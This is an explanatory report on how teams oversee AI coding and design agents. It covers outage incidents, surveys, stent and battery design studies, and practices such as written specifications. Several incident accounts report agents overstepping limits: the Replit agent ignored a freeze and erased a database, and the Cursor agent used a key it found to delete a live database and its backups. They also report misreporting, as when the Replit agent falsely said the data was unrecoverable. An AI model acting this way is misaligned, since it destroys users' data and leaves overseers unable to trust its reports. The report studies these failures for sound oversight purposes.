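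Papapanagiotou (2025) argues that engineers spend much of an outage finding the right dashboards, logs and documents rather than reasoning about them. An agent that gathers the evidence and leaves the reasoning to an engineer could therefore save time without taking away the practice that matters most.

Agents did worse in older tests. *AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026) cites a test on 335 real failures in which the best agent found the right answer 11% of the time. That agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do now. The models in that test also sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and greater accuracy doesn't automatically fix that.

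An agent can reduce a team's total outage time even if its engineers become slower at repairing hard failures, and the total alone doesn't reveal that loss of skill. Suppose a team of five has 100 outages a year. Ninety are routine and last half an hour each, and ten are hard and last four hours each, for a total of 85 hours. An agent then takes over the routine outages and resolves each in six minutes, or 9 hours in all. The engineers are now out of practice and need six hours for each hard outage, or 60 hours in all. The total falls to 69 hours, even though each hard outage lasts 50% longer. It would exceed the original 85 hours only if hard outages averaged more than 7.6 hours. If the agent could also resolve half of the hard outages in an hour each, the total would fall to 44 hours.

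On these invented numbers, the agent is clearly worth having. The team's average repair time also falls, from 51 minutes to 41 in the first case, so a manager watching the average would see no sign of trouble. But each engineer now handles two outages a year instead of 20. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the hard outages, because an hour of losing customers' data does far more harm to the shop than an hour of slow pages.

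Engineers can do without some old skills. In an InfoQ talk that applied Bainbridge's ideas to software incidents, the speaker compared agents with compilers and asked who still writes assembly, the low-level code that compilers produce. Hardly anyone does, and programs are no worse for it. Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgement when they left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because an AI query or web search can easily fix syntax mistakes. But a compiler translates the same program the same way every time, and most programmers can go years without meeting an error in one, whereas an agent's diagnosis is a judgement that someone may have to question. The speaker concluded that teams must keep teaching junior engineers to monitor the automation.

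The argument from speed is convincing for failures that can be repaired safely and whose cause is in the logs, such as a full disk or a faulty release, and for a growing share of unfamiliar failures. It doesn't apply when an outage also disables the agent. The agent may need the same network, login system or logs as the service it is meant to repair, and a working connection to the company that runs the model. An agent that is available 99.9% of the time could therefore still be unavailable in a much larger share of the worst outages. Claude Code was still working on New Year's Eve, but the engineer would have lost it if Claude had failed completely. Bainbridge saw the same danger for operators who had grown used to computer displays that might disappear in an emergency.

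A fast diagnosis also doesn't help much when it repeats the mistake that caused the failure. A better agent at the shop might trace the missing subscribers to the deletion job within seconds and report that the job was working as intended. To reject that report, the engineer would need to know that those customers had paid, but she wouldn't need to be good at debugging.

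## What incident reports show

When the shop discovers that its deletion job has removed paying subscribers, someone will probably write an incident report explaining what failed, who noticed and how the team repaired it. These reports are the nearest thing to direct evidence of how working teams lose control of an agent's errors. A good report lets readers reconstruct what people asked the agent to do, what it did, what they believed in the meantime, and which sign could have shown them they were wrong. Few public reports are that complete. Three of the five incidents described here come with a statement from the user or company involved. Accounts of the other two rely on news reports and commentary.

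### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin tried out an agent from Replit, a platform for building and running applications. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses, wrote about the trial as it happened. Over nine days he had the agent build a web application around a database of business contacts. He then declared a freeze, telling the agent to stop changing anything. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to find that the agent had erased the database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

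The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing stopped the agent's commands from running. Lemkin's second control also depended on the agent's cooperation. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". If it had followed that directive, Lemkin could have refused the deletion. Directability failed because both controls were written instructions, which agents often don't follow.

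Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data" before he discovered the deletion on day nine. But at the end of day eight he still seemed positive, because he liked the agent's writing and the way it responded to ideas.

The agent then told him that nobody could recover the data. The Stack observes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. He was relying on the agent that had just ignored his instructions to tell him whether the data could be recovered. Replit eventually restored it. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, reports that the company acknowledged the deletion and responded by separating development databases from live ones by default. This safeguard does not depend on the agent following instructions.

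The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which many articles repeated, is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. The agent gave this explanation afterwards, when Lemkin questioned it, and had already given him false information about recovery.

### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four unnamed sources on an incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. According to them, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not yet require a second person to review such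 changes.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

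The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. It also calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but this disputes where the event happened, since an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere within Amazon.

AWS wrote an internal report on the December event but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never shared it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell who noticed the interruption or why recovery took as long as it did.

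### Was it "user error"?

In the Financial Times's account, somebody gave Kiro a role, or set of permissions, that allowed it to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so. The interruption would not have happened if the role had been narrower or if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. The explanation "user error, not AI" therefore covers only one of the two causes.

Amazon's best argument is that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. This is a good reason to repair the role. A team can narrow the role's permissions in an afternoon but can't change how a model makes decisions, and a team that blamed the model might wait for a better one and leave the permissions as they were.

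The argument is weaker as an explanation. An engineer who deletes an environment by hand knows she is about to do it, but engineers who let an agent make "certain changes" may not know that it will delete everything and start again. The same broad role is more dangerous when people can't predict what its holder will do, so predictability failed here as well as directability.

The phrase "user error" also covers different mistakes. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Either somebody approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding the request, or somebody had switched off the default. The first mistake calls for clearer requests and the second for stricter settings. Mandatory peer review could help with either, but the public record doesn't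 show which one Amazon was correcting.

### Amazon's retail outages and the outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. A document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times had seen both versions.

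Amazon responded that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

This failure of common ground closely resembles the one over the slides for Vienna. The engineer apparently assumed that the tool had current information about the system, but its information was out of date, and nothing prompted it to ask whether the system had changed. The fluent advice gave the engineer no reason to check the wiki, although the age of the page might have warned anyone who looked at it.

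"AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "AI-assisted changes". If an engineer types in a change on an agent's advice, the change is AI-assisted but written by a person, so the deleted sentence and Amazon's denial could both be true. Last Week in AWS, which comments on Amazon's cloud business, was sarcastic about the distinction. It also quotes Amazon as saying that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". That is true only if the wiki alone caused the incident, and not the tool that relied on it.

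According to internal documents cited by NDTV, an incident on 2 March that Amazon's AI tool Q had partly triggered led to wrong delivery times at checkout, 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. This may be the incident with the wiki. According to the same documents, a change on 5 March that bypassed a formal process led to 6.3 million lost orders, more than fifty times as many. If only one incident involved AI, as Amazon maintains, the far larger loss came from an ordinary lapse in procedure. In both cases, repairing the website could not recover sales to shoppers who had given up.

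Accounts of the new rules differ too. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note by senior vice president Dave Treadwell that required junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior colleague sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. NDTV describes a 90-day programme in which two people had to review each change to critical systems. These accounts are compatible if the rule applied to everyone working on those systems, whether or not they used AI. Extra reviewers would probably have helped on 5 March, but they would have helped less with the wiki, because a reviewer who sees only the change can't tell that it was based on outdated advice.

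### Two database deletions in 2026

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code and used it to reach the database. According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), the agent deleted the database and every backup of its storage volumes with one request to another program.

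Nobody can react fast enough to interrupt a mistake like this. The team could have prevented it by keeping the key out of the agent's reach, or recovered from it with a backup that the key couldn't delete. A backup that the same command can destroy adds little protection.

The reporting on this case is thin. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, confirms the nine-second figure but wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product. Smith's post appeared months later on a community site, and no other account confirms its claim that the key belonged to AWS.

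In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The title of Antipov's (2026) report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, quotes the agent's message: "The database has been destroyed. I am to blame." The agent and the developer did not share an understanding of which database was which, and the agent had permission to act on its mistake. Backups restored only part of the data.

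This developer permanently lost data despite receiving a frank admission, whereas Lemkin recovered everything in the Replit case even though his agent gave him false information. An honest report lets people start repairs sooner, but they still need a complete copy of the data to restore it all.

### Which requirement failed

The table brings the five incidents together. Some entries on what people assumed are inferences from how they had set up the work.

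| Incident | What people assumed | Possible warning | Who noticed, and when | Could they undo it? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent would obey the freeze | Unauthorised changes and fake data in the days before | The user, on returning to the project | Yes, though the agent denied it | Directability |
| Kiro, December 2025 | The agent would make limited changes | The role's broad permissions | Not public | Yes, after a reported 13 hours | Predictability and directability |
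| Amazon retail, March 2026 | The AI tool's advice was current | The age of the wiki page | Not public | The website yes, lost sales no | Common ground |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task would not touch live data | An access key in the code | Unclear; deletion took nine seconds | Not from the deleted backups | Directability and recovery |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The agent was working on a test database | The agent's unlimited permissions | The agent reported it | Partly | Common ground and recovery |

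In four of the five incidents, the agent itself could change or delete something live, and a technical limit would have prevented the damage whatever the agent had misunderstood. None of them clearly resulted from a faulty pull request that a reviewer had read and approved. This fits the earlier finding that people can review code carefully and still let dangerous commands through.

Incident reports can miss the harm that weak code review does. A deleted database is easy to notice, and so is who or what deleted it. But if a reviewer approves the shop's deletion job and it removes the subscribers, the shop will probably record an ordinary bug, because a person accepted the code.

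### Two outages that people suspected AI of causing

People now suspect AI almost automatically when a large outage happens. In October 2025, a failure at AWS took down many websites and applications. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* pointed out that AWS had cut at least hundreds of jobs that July, after Amazon's chief executive had warned that generative AI would lead to layoffs. The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs* also connected the outage to the layoffs.

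AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a different cause, a flaw in conventional automation that had gone unnoticed until then. DynamoDB is a database service, and other programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program regularly drew up plans of which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. The failure went as follows:

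1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, another copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The faster copy cleaned up outdated plans and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in force.

This removed every address for the service in that region, and the automation could not repair the result. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS problem and just over two and a half hours to restore the addresses. By then, a system that manages physical servers had fallen so far behind that it could not catch up. AWS had no established procedure for that situation, so engineers tried several remedies before restarting parts of that system. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

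None of this required an AI agent. Engineers had to take over from automation that had reached a state nobody had planned for, much as Bainbridge described. The flaw was a check that was correct when made but out of date when used, just as a code approval becomes out of date if the code later changes.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 is an even better comparison, because it began with a change that passed through the usual safeguards. Most users of Exchange Online, the company's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day.

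Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes the preliminary report. In July, to fix an earlier problem, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that handle traffic for its online services. The update introduced a defect that made servers stop responding under certain loads. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks and saw no trouble. Its load tests missed the defect because they used only older, weaker machines, which were less susceptible.

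More than three months later, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service when traffic from Teams moved onto it, just as the American working day reached its peak. When servers failed, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Engineers took about three hours from the first high-priority alert to establish that servers were missing and that overall traffic had not risen. Woodruff notes that the usual ways of reversing a bad change did not help because this one was months old.

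The day after the outage began, Microsoft said it was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, instead attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect, but repeats that AI tooling did not cause the change. Microsoft had therefore ruled out AI before it finished working out what went wrong. The denial may still be true, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

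People made and missed errors like these long before agents wrote code, so a missed error on a team with agents is not evidence that the agents weakened the team's oversight. An absence of incidents does not show that oversight is intact either, because a faulty change that an agent made this autumn may not cause trouble until next spring. Woodruff fears that developers are releasing code faster than they can review it, but concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code, and calls the problem an emerging risk.

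### What incident reports leave out

An incident report describes an error that people failed to catch in time. Suppose two teams each report four such errors in a year. One team's agent made 10 errors and people caught 6, while the other's made 100 and people caught 96. Their incident reports could look identical, even though one team caught 60% of the errors and the other 96%.

Counts of incidents involving agents can mislead unless they are compared with how much of the work agents do. If agents write 80% of a company's changes and cause half of its incidents, people cause the other half with a quarter as many changes, so the agents' changes cause incidents a quarter as often. Even this comparison would be incomplete, because people may have kept the harder jobs.

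Companies also choose what to publish. AWS promises a public summary when an event has "broad and significant customer impact". DynamoDB's failure clearly met that standard, while an interruption to one cost-reporting service in one region probably didn't. The policy is reasonable for informing customers, but it leaves out small failures that could teach others how oversight breaks down. The Kiro case became public only because employees talked to a newspaper.

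Most people who discuss these incidents publicly have a stake in how they are explained. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if people blame the user. Employees who dislike the company's push for AI tools may prefer to blame the agent, and the Financial Times reported that the outages had led some employees to doubt that push. Security companies benefit from alarm about agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker, and its publisher, Cyera, sells a product called Agent Guardian. The collection may be useful for studying how agents cause harm, but it can't show how often this happens.

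News coverage also favours sudden, total losses. Typical headlines include *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (TechRadar) and *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware), and both stories rest on allegations. Repetition can make a case look better supported than it is. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists several articles on Kiro alongside Amazon's reply, but much of that coverage relies on the same four unnamed people.

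Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The fake data in Lemkin's trial looks like a reason to stop now that we know how the trial ended. But at the time he also had eight days of useful work from the same agent, and many people have had similar complaints about an agent without losing a database. Likewise, the shift in Teams traffic before Microsoft's outage was normal and would have been harmless without the defect. Researchers can't tell from incident reports alone whether a sign was a good warning, because the reports leave out the times it appeared and nothing went wrong.

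Incident reports are better at showing that a failure is possible and how it happened. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can ignore a freeze, or that a backup can be lost along with the data.

### Surveys of AI-related outages

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, which the debugging company Undo carried out in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. And 93% said an AI hallucination had led people to misdiagnose the cause of a problem.

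Undo's commercial interest aside, all the companies it surveyed develop critical software on complex codebases. The question also sets a low bar, because a single incident in a large organisation is enough for a yes. If a company has *k* incidents in six months, and each has a probability *q* of involving AI tools, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such incident is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

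If each of eight independent incidents has a one-in-five chance of involving AI tools, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The survey's headline figure could therefore arise even if AI tools had nothing to do with four out of five incidents. The figure also doesn't show whether the total number of incidents has risen. Other results are estimates of things that leaders can't easily see, such as the share of AI-generated code that reaches production before engineers fully understand it (35%).

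Woodruff cites several measurements that don't depend on leaders' impressions. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, studied about 22,000 developers and found that production incidents per pull request were up 242.7% on teams that had adopted AI heavily. CodeRabbit, the code review vendor, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues per AI-generated request and 6.45 per human-written one. The Faros figure is more relevant because it concerns errors that reached users, but teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

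The 2025 study from DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, similarly linked AI adoption to higher output and less stable releases. That conclusion goes against Google's interest, because Google sells AI coding tools. This is also a correlation, and it concerns the tools of 2025.

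## How oversight works in design and hardware engineering teams

After a software failure, a team can often restore an earlier version, but a company that has installed 500 faulty brackets has to find and replace them. Hardware teams therefore have even more reason than software teams to catch an agent's error early, but there is far less evidence on how well they do it. Software researchers have surveyed hundreds of developers and analysed thousands of code reviews. The most direct hardware study involved two engineers at one company, and the larger experiments on design teams mostly used students and AI systems much weaker than today's.

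### What design agents do

A mechanical engineer usually draws a part in a CAD (computer-aided design) program and tests it in a finite-element simulation, which divides the part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. She then changes the drawing and tests it again. Agents can now do much of this work. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that proposes a concept, builds the CAD model, checks its performance and optimises its structure.

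In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The agent could set about 1,650 values describing the stent's shape and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. It reduced the strain in the most strained bends by 32%, for $19 in model costs. Tosca, an industrial optimisation program, reduced it by 10% from the same starting design with the same number of simulations.

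Nobody intervened while the agent worked, but people had already decided what to simulate, what counted as an improvement and which limits the stent had to meet. The agent also had to predict the results of each design it submitted. Its predictions of the strain score were inaccurate in the first round, but from the fourth round on, the errors were smaller than the random variation between simulations. These predictions could help a supervisor, because a large error shows that the agent has misjudged the part.

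Agents also search for trade-offs. In *Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026), agents designed a 400-volt battery pack with as much capacity as possible within limits on size, temperature and current. An agent working alone could stop once it had a valid design and was confident that it could not meaningfully improve the design. Over 30 attempts, its packs averaged 72 amp-hours. When a second agent commented on its progress, the average rose to 141. Nearly every attempt met all the requirements, with or without the second agent, so an engineer who checked a 72 amp-hour pack against them would find nothing wrong and might never learn that nearly twice the capacity was possible.

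### What a simulation leaves out

Before a stent can be expanded inside a blood vessel, someone has to crimp it onto a balloon. Simulating the whole process took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 hours for one of the agent's designs, so Starostina and colleagues left crimping out of the model the agent used. When they later tested an earlier design by the agent in the full model, it was still 14% less strained than the original, but it needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing bends touched. No one could have found either problem by reading the results of the agent's own simulations, however carefully.

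That later check was itself a simulation. A physical test also requires a prototype, so a team can't repeat it after every change the way a coding agent reruns its tests.

A simulation can also run to completion and look plausible but implement incorrect physics. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) calls this a "false summit". The paper describes how a researcher used Codex and Claude Code to simulate the growth of graphene, a form of carbon, in a furnace, with no experience of that kind of simulation. In one false summit, a chemical reaction seemed to be using up methane, but the apparent loss came from an equation that ignored changes in the gas's density. In another case, the agent defended incorrect results through three revisions with sophisticated physical arguments.

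The paper uses "silent drift" to describe an unchecked number or assumption that carries over from one stage to the next. An inlet gas speed about four times too high went unnoticed for 13 prompts. The researcher caught such errors by setting a numerical test before each stage, such as checking that no methane disappears when the reaction is switched off. This was one project by one novice, using models from spring 2026. A specialist would probably have noticed some of the errors sooner, but teams without one have the most reason to ask an agent for help.

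In structural engineering, *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) warns that language models can confuse a beam's span with its total length or mistake the direction of a load. The simulation then gives precise results for the wrong beam or load. The paper's framework checks for these errors before running the simulation.

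Even a correct simulation can make the wrong change look like an improvement. In early trials with the stent, some of the model's proposals made it longer. This lowered the percentage by which it shortened during expansion, but brought no real improvement. Starostina and colleagues therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

### Two engineers supervising one agent

In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) tested an agent on a real type of task at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. The agent had to prepare the loads for a strength analysis of a structure at the rear of an engine. Compared with the previous delivery, the new data had a different file format, different units, different names for some points, and a 4% correction to forces in one direction.

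An unfamiliar file format would stop an ordinary script, and the wrong names would make the later simulation fail. The other two differences were more dangerous because they would cause no error message. If a script read pounds of force as newtons, for example, every force would be too small by a factor of 4.4, and a weak part could appear strong.

One engineer, who was used to agents, approved the agent's plan and inspected its script and files at the end. The other, who was new to agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before continuing. Both got the same correct output. The agent then repeated the task ten times without an engineer and succeeded every time.

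Ten successes are less conclusive than they sound. If an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least

0.05^(1/*k*).

For ten attempts this is 74%, so the result doesn't rule out an agent that fails one time in four. Showing a success rate of at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and 99% would take 299.

The study also can't show which style of supervision catches errors better, because the agent made none that mattered. It did reveal that the company's written procedures left out steps that experienced engineers had been supplying from their own knowledge. Those steps had to be added to the documents while the researchers were developing the agent. The 4% correction was easier for the agent to handle because someone had already written it into the task description.

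### Earlier experiments with human–AI design teams

Before language models could do this work, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Penn State and elsewhere ran controlled experiments with more specialised AI. In the best known, *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021), teams worked with or without help from a deep-learning system on a design problem that changed abruptly partway through. The AI improved the initial performance of weak teams but hurt strong teams both before and after the change.

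In a truss bridge design task, the AI could produce better designs than people could. McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023), in *Focus and Modality*, explain the results by saying that the better designers became lethargic and relied too much on the AI, which resembles complacency in other automated work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* instead mentions cognitive overload and misplaced confidence, which together created an "illusion of success". The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because lethargic designers need a reason to think for themselves, while overloaded ones need less to deal with.

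The same summary reports that people often blamed themselves when the AI performed poorly, lost confidence in their own ability, and kept following its bad suggestions. A supervisor who reacts this way will be least willing to overrule an agent when it is performing poorly.

Other experiments used HyForm, an online platform where people design delivery drones. *When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) compared 37 people who could ask an AI for drone designs with 33 who could not. Most participants were students with limited design experience. The AI helped most with moderately complex goals and less with the hardest ones.

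Results for teams were more encouraging than those from the bridge experiment. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) found that teams with AI help performed better and adapted better to disruptions. *Adaptation Through Communication* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared all-human teams of five with teams in which AI replaced two members. After an unexpected change in the problem, the mixed teams did about as well as the all-human teams but had more trouble coordinating. The AI had not been trained on the new version of the problem, so the people had to communicate more to use it.

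AI also managed teams. In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, Gyory, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2022) gave some teams a human "process manager" and others an AI one. *Is It Human or Is It Artificial Intelligence?* (Gyory, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) describes the set-up in more detail. The experiment involved 199 engineering students, with 16 teams under human managers and 15 under AI. Each team had two drone designers, two delivery planners and a coordinator who passed messages between them, and tried to earn as much profit as possible in two 20-minute sessions.

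The manager, either a human or an AI, could send one of 12 fixed messages every two and a half minutes, such as a request that the drone designers communicate more. The AI manager tracked how often team members talked and acted, and stepped in when this differed by more than one standard deviation from data on earlier successful teams. Teams did equally well under human and AI managers. About three quarters of the participants thought their manager was an AI. Those who thought it was human rated the messages as more helpful, but whether it actually was human made no difference to the ratings.

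An AI manager of this kind could detect that two designers had stopped talking. But it might not detect that a team was solving the wrong problem if the team talked and worked like earlier successful teams.

These experiments are weak evidence of how today's agents would affect a team. The AI could do only one narrow job, and the students, who worked for 40 minutes, had no professional habits or customers. The result for strong teams is still worth retesting, because companies may give agents to their best engineers first.

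### What it means for an engineer to sign off a design

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the documents for many designs that affect public safety, such as those for buildings and bridges, and so take responsibility for them. Many states exempt engineers who design a manufacturer's own products, so a company's internal review may be the only approval a machine part gets.

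The legal idea behind the engineer's signature is "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement *Responsible Charge* cites a model law that defines the term as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The engineer must be involved from conception to completion, so reviewing the drawings without having taken part in the design doesn't count. This is stricter than ordinary code review, in which the reviewer often sees a change only when it is finished.

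It is less clear how the standard applies to agents. NSPE allows the engineer to leave decisions to "others" if she directs and controls them. If an agent can be one of those others, an engineer who chooses the loads, sets the limits, approves the plan and checks the results could plausibly be in responsible charge. If it can't, she would have to make every engineering decision herself. That would be hard with the stent, where the agent set more than 1,200 values during its run.

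The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings together the state licensing boards, adopted a statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026, noting that it was not law in Idaho. Under the statement, licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility, must not use AI to work outside their competence, and must check its output independently. AI results should also come with clear documentation of the methods, data and assumptions behind them. The American Society of Civil Engineers also says that AI can't replace a licensed engineer's judgment, according to *The Critical Importance of Governing the Usage of Artificial Intelligence*.

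These statements establish who is responsible but give little guidance on how much checking is enough. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, an announcement for an October 2026 event, says a working group is still examining how agentic AI affects engineers' obligations.

### A bracket that nobody tested for vibration

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to lighten a steel bracket that holds a 10-kilogram pump on a machine. She specifies the bolt positions, the maximum stress and a steady load of three times the pump's weight. She doesn't mention that the pump's motor turns 50 times a second and shakes the bracket slightly with each turn.

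The agent removes a rib that carries little stress and makes the back plate thinner. The new bracket is a third lighter and stays within the stress limit, but it has only 40% of the old one's stiffness. This matters because every part has a natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates after a knock. For a mass *m* on a support of stiffness *k*, it is

*f* = √(*k*/*m*) / 2π.

If the old bracket and pump vibrated at 80 hertz (cycles per second), the new combination vibrates at 80 × √0.4, or about 51 hertz, almost exactly the speed of the motor. The bracket then has to carry the motor's shaking force multiplied by

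1 / √((1 − *r*²)² + (2*ζr*)²),

where *r* is the motor's frequency divided by the natural frequency and *ζ* measures how quickly vibrations die away. With a typical *ζ* of 0.02, the multiplier rises from 1.6 to about 22. The bracket can hold the pump's weight indefinitely while the motor is off, but it may crack after a few weeks of use.

An experienced colleague would have had several occasions to ask about this:

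- When she read the request, she might have asked how fast the pump runs. The agent treated the listed load as complete.
- When she set up the simulation, she might have added a vibration check out of habit, even if the company's written procedure left it out. The agent followed the procedure.
- Before she removed the rib, she might have asked why somebody had put it there. The agent removed it because the simulation showed little stress in it.
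- When she saw how flexible the new bracket was, she might have asked whether that mattered. The agent reported, correctly, that the design met every requirement.

The engineer takes the lack of questions to mean that her request was complete, as Gary did with the slides for Vienna. Her reviewer compares the results with the request, which has the same gap. The request specified a steady load, so the laboratory then hangs a weight from a prototype, and the prototype passes.

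A current model can explain resonance and might well ask about the motor, while a human colleague might forget to. Nobody seems to have measured how often models ask or people forget. At the end of its run, the stent agent listed changes it had been unable to make, so agents can point out limits in the set-up they are given. But the list was about the stent's shape, not missing loads.

An engineer in responsible charge would have had to decide for herself which loads the bracket must withstand, and so would have had a good opportunity to think of the motor. Adding a vibration simulation at that point might have taken an hour. Once 500 pumps are running on the new brackets, the company has to replace every bracket and decide whether customers can safely use the pumps in the meantime.

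## Which practices keep errors noticeable and correctable

The pump's maker could have avoided replacing 500 brackets if somebody had asked how fast the motor turns, and the shop would still have its subscribers if somebody had asked what "inactive" means. A team can organise its work to make such questions more likely, or to limit the damage when nobody asks them. Support for the practices that might achieve this ranges from a controlled experiment to a sensible argument alone.

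### Writing down what a change is for

In spec-driven development, a team agrees on a written specification before an agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as a version-controlled contract between people and agents, and as the source for the code, tests and documentation. The shop's specification might be a single page that gives the purpose of the job, defines "inactive", lists what must be kept (such as invoices) and includes a few example customers. The developer would show it to the sales department before the agent started, and someone there could object to defining "inactive" as "no login for 24 months" even if they couldn't read code.

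This works only if a person with the missing knowledge reads the page. If the developer lets the agent draft the specification and approves it alone, the specification, code and tests may all contain the same misreading and still be consistent with each other.

Díaz and colleagues drew mostly on practitioners' reports, talks and tools, and knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured the effects of spec-driven development. Park and colleagues found that developers already manage the work of supervision by concentrating their effort on planning and by putting guidance they keep repeating into files that agents can reuse. This suggests developers find the effort worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors. Agents may also ignore what the files contain, and somebody has to keep the files current, because outdated files will mislead people, as Amazon's wiki did.

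Some questions come up only during the work, so a specification can't settle them. When one does, the developer can record what she or the agent decided, the alternatives, and what would break if someone reversed the decision. "The empty accounts hold invoices, so don't delete them" would have been enough to stop the colleague who deleted them seven months later. Díaz and colleagues point out that without such notes, a team can find out why a piece of code exists only by reconstructing a conversation that rarely survives. An agent can draft the note in seconds, but the developer has to check that the reason is right. Notes work better for single facts than for the broader sense of a program's design that Naur thought nobody could write down.

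A team can also require developers to explain a change to a colleague before merging it, in their own words and without the agent's summary. The most useful questions are about consequences, such as what would happen to a customer who pays but never logs in. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives this practice some indirect support. The AI users who tried to understand the code learned more than the others, but they chose that approach themselves, so it may not have caused the difference.

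Ten minutes of explanation for each of 300 changes adds up to 50 hours, which is all the reviewing time the team in the earlier example had in a week. Explanations therefore make sense mainly for changes that could do serious harm.

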